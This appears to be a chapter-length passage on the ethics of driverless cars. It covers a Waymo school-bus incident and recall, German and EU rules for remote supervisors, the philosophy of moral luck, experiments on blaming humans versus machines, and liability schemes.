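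An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars in the lane beside the Waymo car then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

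The software had behaved better than four human drivers until the agent answered. Markey's office asks whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Both explanations are less likely because the agent wasn't overseas, where the staff without American licences work. Outdated images are also less likely because the car had stopped before it sent the question, and the NTSB's account gives no sign that the signals changed in the meantime. The agency has not explained why the agent answered "no". The wording may have contributed, because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off, so the reply didn't show which the agent had got wrong.

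All the companies say that their software ignores dangerous advice, but Markey's office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on this. The case does show a limit to what the software can catch. When an agent suggests a path, the software can check whether anyone is in the way. The agent in Austin instead supplied a fact that determined whether a traffic rule applied, and the way past the bus may well have been clear. Drivers have to stop for school buses because a child might run out a moment later, and checking only for people already in view would not account for that risk.

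Good advice can reduce errors overall and still cause new ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that cars send agents 1,000 questions about school buses. The software alone would get 100 wrong, and the agents get 2% wrong regardless of the software's answer. If the cars always follow the agents, 20 errors remain instead of 100. The software would also have made two of those 20, so the agents have corrected 98 errors and introduced 18.

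A safer design would treat the answer as evidence. Suppose the software puts the chance of active signals at 80% and the agent, who is wrong 2% of the time, answers "No". By Bayes' rule, the chance that the signals are on after all is

(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) ≈ 7.5%

That is far too high for driving past a bus full of children when the car could wait a little longer instead. If a second agent independently gave the same answer, the chance would fall to about 0.2%. But two people looking at the same poor image might make the same mistake, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

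### The recall and the query into the remedy

By then, Waymo had recalled its software over a different fault involving school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation. Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars that had stopped or slowed for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on to clear the road.

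Waymo knew of 12 citations for this between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. It installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. The correction stopped the cars from putting clearing the road ahead of waiting for the bus. But school officials in Austin told CBS News that they had issued another citation after Waymo said it had fixed the problem (*Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*).

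The 12 January event happened about two months after the correction. The car stopped and sent a question before moving, so it may no longer have had the original fault. Software that stops a car from driving on just to get out of the way can still let it drive on when a person has told it that no rule applies. According to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, a Waymo car illegally passed another Austin school bus on 25 March.

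In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and most of the incidents happened after the remedy was supposedly complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it.

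Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* notes that NHTSA also wants to identify what caused the later incidents. If the software started the cars moving by itself, Waymo has to correct it again. If agents gave wrong answers, Waymo may need clearer questions, better images or a rule that one person's "No" is not enough. Waymo measures its agents on speed as well as accuracy, which gives them a reason to hurry.

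### The German technical supervisor and the EU operator

American companies largely decide for themselves what remote staff may do. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires every driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres. The EU's approval rules define a "remote intervention operator", but only for vehicles whose safety concept includes one.

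| | German technical supervisor | EU remote intervention operator (2022 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off the ADS | must do so at once when the vehicle signals the need | may do so |
| Approving a manoeuvre | must assess the vehicle's proposal, and approve it if the data allow a judgment and it doesn't endanger traffic | may confirm the vehicle's proposal while it is at a standstill |
| After a safety stop | must contact the passengers at once and take steps to secure traffic | may request a manoeuvre at up to 6 km/h to a better place nearby |

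Unlike the German Act, which imposes duties, the EU definition mostly lists what the operator may do. The EU operator may also change the route, help passengers or request a safe stop, but must not drive. The European Commission lets member states regulate how these vehicles operate in traffic, so a shuttle with EU approval can still need a technical supervisor in Germany.

Neither role involves choosing between harms in an unavoidable accident. In Germany, the vehicle's accident-avoidance system makes that choice, under the limits on weighing lives described earlier. The supervisor typically acts when the vehicle has stopped because it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down truck. The supervisor must not approve a manoeuvre that would endanger traffic, and the vehicle must refuse one that would endanger people. The EU operator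 confirms manoeuvres only at a standstill, when there is no imminent collision to avoid.

Remote staff can still affect who faces danger. Suppose a car on a fast road in Germany signals a fault, and its remote supervisor switches off the automated driving, which makes the car bring itself to a stop. Stopping protects people ahead from a faulty vehicle but may expose the passengers to traffic from behind. German law requires the supervisor to act immediately, without comparing the two risks, and the software chooses where to stop.

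## Moral luck and the assignment of blame after a crash

The remote agent who wrongly answered "No" about the school bus in Austin was lucky, because the Waymo car drove past the bus and hit nobody. If a child had run out, the agent would have made the same mistake, but most people would have blamed them far more for it. This is moral luck, where blame or praise depends on factors a person did not control.

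### Two equally careless drivers

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the expression "moral luck" in a 1976 essay, which the website The Information Philosopher reproduces. One of his examples is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one beside him in the cab, and may want to make some kind of amends. Williams calls this feeling "agent-regret". Other people rightly try to comfort the driver, but they would have doubts about him if he got over the death too easily.

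In *Moral Luck* (1979), Nagel describes a driver who is slightly negligent because he has not had his brakes checked recently. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop, he will blame himself for the death, but if no child appears, he has only the missed check to blame himself for. Two equally negligent drivers can therefore deserve very different amounts of blame by our ordinary standards.

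Nagel suggests that in cases of negligence our judgments roughly follow a product:

overall blame = fault × seriousness of the outcome

The idea that blame depends on the harm caused can only be approximately true, because taken literally it would clear every careless driver who hits nobody. But it fits the way the law treats drunk drivers. A drunk driver who swerves onto an empty pavement commits a much less serious offence than one who swerves into pedestrians, though both are equally reckless.

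Such judgments conflict with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle. Under this principle, we can judge people morally only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on factors under their control. The principle is hard to give up. If a woman steps on your toes, you stop blaming her once you learn that somebody pushed her.

It is also hard to apply consistently, because luck affects circumstances as well as outcomes. Nagel imagines a man who left Germany on business in 1930 and led a quiet life in Argentina, but who might have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed. Similarly, luck determines whether a supervisor who would panic in an emergency ever faces one, as well as whether a supervisor who looks away from the road hurts anyone.

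### Whether outcomes should count

Michael Zimmerman defends the Control Principle by separating the scope of responsibility from its degree. The driver who kills the child is responsible for more things than the other driver is, since he is responsible for a death, but he is no more blameworthy.

Anyone who takes this view has to explain why our reactions to the two drivers differ so much. One explanation is that we rarely know how careless someone was, and a bad outcome is evidence. Suppose a tenth of supervisors are careless, and a careless one is five times as likely to have a crash. Before a crash, the chance that a given supervisor is careless is 10%. After one, it is

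(0.1 × 5) / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 36%

A crash is some evidence that the supervisor wasn't paying attention, so it is reasonable to suspect her more after one. But once reviewers have watched video of where she was looking, the crash adds almost nothing to what they know about her attention. This reason for judging people by outcomes is therefore weaker for test cars and robotaxis, which record far more than ordinary cars do.

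David Enoch points out that we already judge some decisions without regard to their results. A basketball coach has to pick a player to take the last shot of a tied game. Whether she picked well depends on what she knew about her players, and a miss doesn't make it a bad choice.

Michael Moore thinks outcomes matter morally. We resent people who cause harm more than those who only risk it, and we feel guiltier when we cause it ourselves. He thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. He adds that by "luck" we usually mean something freakish. A gunman who hits his target isn't lucky in that sense just because no hurricane blew the bullet off course. By the same standard, a child running into a city street is hardly a freak event, so the driver with bad brakes can't blame the death on bad luck.

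Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin object that moral luck leads to absurd results on the road. Nagel exempts drivers who are entirely without fault, but Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that no driver is faultless, because everyone who drives knowingly puts others at some risk. If the slightest fault were enough to make someone gravely blameworthy for a death, every driver who has ever killed anyone would be gravely blameworthy. Nagel can avoid this result by treating blame as the product of fault and the seriousness of the outcome, since a driver whose fault is tiny can then bear very little blame even for a death. But this doesn't explain why an outcome that depends on chance should affect blame at all.

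Susan Wolf argues in *The Moral of Moral Luck* that equally negligent drivers are equally blameworthy, but that one who kills a child ought to feel worse and do more about it. She describes a nameless virtue of taking responsibility for the consequences of our actions beyond what justice requires, much as a generous person gives more than they owe. Moore replies that if the driver ought to blame himself more, we have no good reason to deny that he is more to blame. Moore's reply isn't decisive, because we can owe someone an apology or money without deserving to be punished. For review after a crash, it seems right to let punishment depend on what a person controlled and compensation on what happened to the victim.

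### The programmer, the supervisor and the owner

Suppose a programmer carelessly gives too little weight to cyclists' risk, and the error causes one extra injury for every 10 million kilometres of driving. A human driver with the same fault, driving 15,000 kilometres a year, would have about a 1 in 670 chance each year of injuring someone because of it. If the programmer's code runs in 5,000 robotaxis that each cover 80,000 kilometres a year, they would injure about 40 extra cyclists a year in total, and between roughly 28 and 52 in 19 years out of 20.

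Luck therefore has very little effect on the outcome of the programmer's mistake. She can't know who will be injured or where, but she could have known that a mistake like this would injure some people, so we can blame her for those injuries even under the Control Principle. A programmer who makes the same mistake at a company with 20 cars has an 85% chance of getting through the year without an injury. Part of the resulting difference in blame is fair, because both programmers know how many cars will run their code, and the one with the larger fleet has more reason to check it. But neither controls whether a colleague spots the error in time.

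Even if a programmer makes no mistakes, her software will injure people, because some accidents are unavoidable. She resembles Williams's blameless lorry driver, except that she knew beforehand that someone would be injured.

A supervisor's luck is much less predictable. She may watch cars for years without an emergency and then have one on an evening when she is tired. Uber dismissed or retrained other test operators who broke its phone policy, while the operator in Tempe received a criminal sentence. She may have been more careless than they were, but a pedestrian also happened to cross the road while she was looking down.

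How much blame a supervisor deserves for failing should also depend on how hard it was to succeed. Philip Swenson argues that luck in circumstances is not unfair if everyone has the same expected balance of praise and blame. By his calculation, someone with a 90% chance of saving a drowning child earns 10 units of praise for succeeding or 90 units of blame for failing. Since 0.9 × 10 = 0.1 × 90, her expected total is zero, the same as for a person who never meets a drowning child.

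If a supervisor has only a 10% chance of preventing a crash, the figures are reversed. She would deserve 90 units of praise for succeeding and only 10 units of blame for failing. The 10% has to be the chance an attentive person in her seat would have had. Otherwise she could reduce her blame by watching television, which would lower her chance of success.

The owner who sends out a car with worn brakes or dirty sensors is closest to Nagel's driver. Though he isn't in the car, he could have had it serviced, and he doesn't control whether it encounters a pedestrian. Engineers could make luck matter much less in his case by preventing the car from making trips until somebody has serviced it. An owner who maintains the car properly hasn't been negligent, although Kauppinen would still make him bear slightly more of the risk for choosing to travel that way.

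### What deciding in advance does to luck

When a human driver swerves in an emergency, luck affects both the driver and the people nearby. If a company decides in advance how its cars will respond, its luck averages out over many emergencies, so it can predict its yearly number of injuries fairly well, much as an insurer does. But whether a particular cyclist is hit still depends on luck.

Patrick Lin is troubled that self-driving cars could kill people who would otherwise have lived, even if the cars make roads safer. If they cut American road deaths from 32,000 to 16,000 a year, they might do so by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that the same is true of other safety features. A glued-in windscreen can delay a rescue so that someone bleeds to death, but having one was still in that person's interest because it lowered his risk. Likewise, a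 friend who advises you to fly because it is safer than going by boat has given you good advice, even if the plane crashes.

Their reply holds only if no identifiable group faces a higher risk than before. If a trade-off rule lowers everyone's risk, the people the car still hits have had bad luck. If the rule lowers the total risk by moving danger onto cyclists, an injured cyclist can object to the rule itself, because somebody chose that distribution and could have estimated how many cyclists it would injure. Deciding in advance therefore removes most of the luck for the people who decide, but not for the people on the road.

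### How knowing the outcome changes the verdict

Crash investigators nearly always know the outcome of the decisions they review. People tend to judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly, which psychologists call outcome bias. In 1988, Baron and Hershey found that people rated the same medical decision worse if the patient had died. Meder and colleagues found the same pattern with cars, where fewer people approved of a swerve if it had hit someone.

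Kneer and Machery tested whether people think outcomes should affect blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants who compared two stories that differed only in the outcome tended to find both people equally blameworthy. Participants who read just one of the stories blamed the person more when the harm was greater. Their judgment of how negligent the person had been explained nearly all of this effect. They apparently took the harm as a sign of carelessness and blamed the person for that.

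Crash investigators study the case in which a supervisor looked away and somebody died, but not the many cases in which other supervisors looked away for just as long and nothing happened. An agency could correct for this by collecting matching incidents that ended harmlessly and asking assessors to rate them alongside the crash, without revealing which case was the crash.

### When people blame the car and when they blame the driver

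Mayer, Buchner and Bell tested whether people judge the same act differently when a machine performs it, in *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023). Participants saw sketches of a vehicle that could not avoid a crash by braking or swerving. It either hit an obstacle, killing the person inside, or killed one, two or five pedestrians. Participants rated the action from 1 ("very reprehensible") to 6 ("very justifiable").

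In the first experiment, 187 people judged a human driver and 173 judged an automated car. The average ratings were 3.64 for the driver and 3.18 for the car. The second experiment divided 755 people into three groups, one of which judged an automated car controlled by a system called "Alina".

| Action | Human driver | "Alina" | Automated car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills the person inside to save one pedestrian | 3.79 | 3.50 | 3.24 |
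| Kills the person inside to save five pedestrians | 4.18 | 4.00 | 3.71 |
| Kills one pedestrian | 3.12 | 2.84 | 2.62 |
| Kills five pedestrians | 2.47 | 2.08 | 1.91 |

Participants preferred the same actions whoever was driving, but they rated the human driver more favourably in every row. The average gap between the driver and the unnamed car was 0.53 points, a little less than the difference in ratings between killing one pedestrian and killing five.

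Participants may have had a good reason for this. A driver has a split second to decide, while the people who programmed the car had time to think. Story (2022) argues in *Driving with the Machine* that this often makes designers better candidates for blame than drivers. But the name "Alina" closed almost half of the gap, and a name doesn't change how much time anyone has to decide. So part of the difference looks like a bias, which a manufacturer could reduce by giving its software a friendly name.

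Blame shifts when a person and a machine share control. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad and colleagues studied cars in which either the person or the machine drives and the other can intervene. In what they call a missed intervention, both make a mistake, because one drives badly and the other fails to correct it. People blamed the machine significantly less in these cases than when the car was fully automated, where the machine's blame averaged about 76 out of 100.

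We would expect people to blame the machine somewhat less when it shares control with a driver, since in a fully automated car it makes both mistakes itself. But the journal version has a stronger finding in its title, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so they don't seem to have excused the machine because they expected less of it. They even gave some blame to the passengers of fully automated cars, who had no part in the decision. The researchers suggest that people may think passengers accept some responsibility by getting in.

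If both sets of results hold in real cases, a company that fears blame has a reason to keep a person in charge of its cars, even if that person can't prevent a crash.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame despite having had little control over what happened. The title refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to absorb the force and protect the people inside. Elish's analogy reverses the roles, since the human takes the damage and protects the reputation of the machine and its makers.

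A level 2 driver, a test operator or a remote agent could end up in this position. The operator in Tempe only partly fits, because she could have watched the road and deserved some blame. But Uber's software and weak supervision also contributed to the crash, and she was the only person to face charges.

Some people accept responsibility before any crash happens. Story rode in a Tesla with Charlie, a former student who supervises its automated driving. Charlie said he would feel "100% responsible" if he hit someone while not paying attention, and at least mostly responsible even if he had been paying attention. He may be too hard on himself, since an attentive driver can't prevent every mistake the software makes.

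An experiment with drones shows how the design of a supervisor's screen can affect this feeling. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to watch ten videos of a delivery drone running into problems such as bad weather. After each video, participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system had greyed out any unsafe ones, leaving some participants with all six actions and others with four, two or one. Every participant's last flight ended in a crash, and they then rated how responsible they felt.

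Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the other groups. They also felt that they had done less to cause it and had understood less about it. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference to these judgements. Yet the one-action group had made the best decisions on the earlier flights, as expected, because the system always left the correct action available. Reducing the choice from six actions to four or two did not significantly improve decisions.

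The effect on how people judged the machine is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI system's responsibility did not change, but in the results they differed significantly between participants with one action and those with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. The participants were novices with nothing real at stake, and the study measured how responsible they felt, not how much others would have blamed them.

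Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening a supervisor's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But the results may be more worrying than that, because every available action in the last flight led to a crash, and participants with two or more actions felt responsible for a crash they could not have prevented. A company could create the same sense of responsibility by adding a second button that makes no difference. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices", which they say should not count as human oversight. If a remote agent must approve the only path the software proposes, and refusing leaves the car stuck in traffic, a reviewer should ask what else the agent could have done before assigning any blame.

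### Compensation, apologies and review, and what each costs

Williams notes that we can expect someone to pay for damage just because it would be unfair to leave the cost with the victim, even if we don't think they did anything wrong. Strict liability turns this into law by making people or firms pay for the harm their activity causes, whether or not they were careless. Nagel thinks this may be useful in law but would be irrational as a moral judgment. Strict liability spares an injured child's family from having to prove that anyone was negligent, but a careful company and a careless one pay the same for the same injury, so the payment doesn't show which did wrong.

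Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also reject making the user of the particular car pay for the crash, because they regard that person as merely unlucky. They would share the cost among all users through a tax or mandatory insurance, perhaps based partly on distance. If 100,000 users have ten crashes a year, each costing €1 million, everyone would pay €100 instead of ten people paying €1 million each. Sharing the cost removes nearly all the luck for users. However, it charges people who can't change the software, and it gives the manufacturer less reason to improve the software unless the manufacturer also pays something.

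In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when a vehicle that is driving itself injures someone (Singh and Singh, 2025, *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles*). The insurer can limit its liability if somebody altered the software without permission or failed to install a required update, and it can recover money from that person. This brings luck back for careless owners, because if two of them ignore the same update, only the one whose car hits somebody can be billed. A small fine for every missed update would treat them alike, but it would require monitoring every car.

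Making the manufacturer pay puts the cost on the party that can correct the software. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin cite Marchant and Lindor's warning that full liability could stop companies from developing automated cars, while full protection from liability would remove a reason to make them safer. They favour partial liability, but no protection for a company that knowingly sells cars with serious defects because repairs cost too much, as they say happened with the Ford Pinto. Since they wrote in 2014, companies have put thousands of driverless cars on American roads, so the fear that liability would prevent development now looks exaggerated. A more lasting problem is that large fleets make injuries predictable. A company that expects 40 injured cyclists a year can add the compensation to its fares instead of correcting the software, if that is cheaper.

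Money also can't replace an apology. Story thinks that even a blameless user of a self-driving car should not see herself as a mere spectator, and may rightly want to make amends. Wojtowicz, in *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, looks to tort law and restorative justice for ways to respond to faultless harm without blaming anyone. Restorative justice often brings the victim together with the person who caused the harm, but with a driverless car it is unclear who should take part. A programmer could meet the cyclist's family, but hundreds of people may have worked on the software, and perhaps none of them feels that they caused the crash.

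Reviewers can reduce outcome bias by judging the decision instead of its result. They would ask what the software or the supervisor did with the information available, and treat near misses like crashes. The NTSB did something close to this when it investigated the school bus incident in Austin, even though the car hit nobody. If one such mistake in a thousand injures someone, an agency that waits for injuries has one case to learn from instead of a thousand. But someone has to find and study the other 999. Reviewers also need an agreed standard for a good decision, and the law often has none for choosing between one person and another. Even if they find the decision was sound, the person the car hit will still have medical bills.
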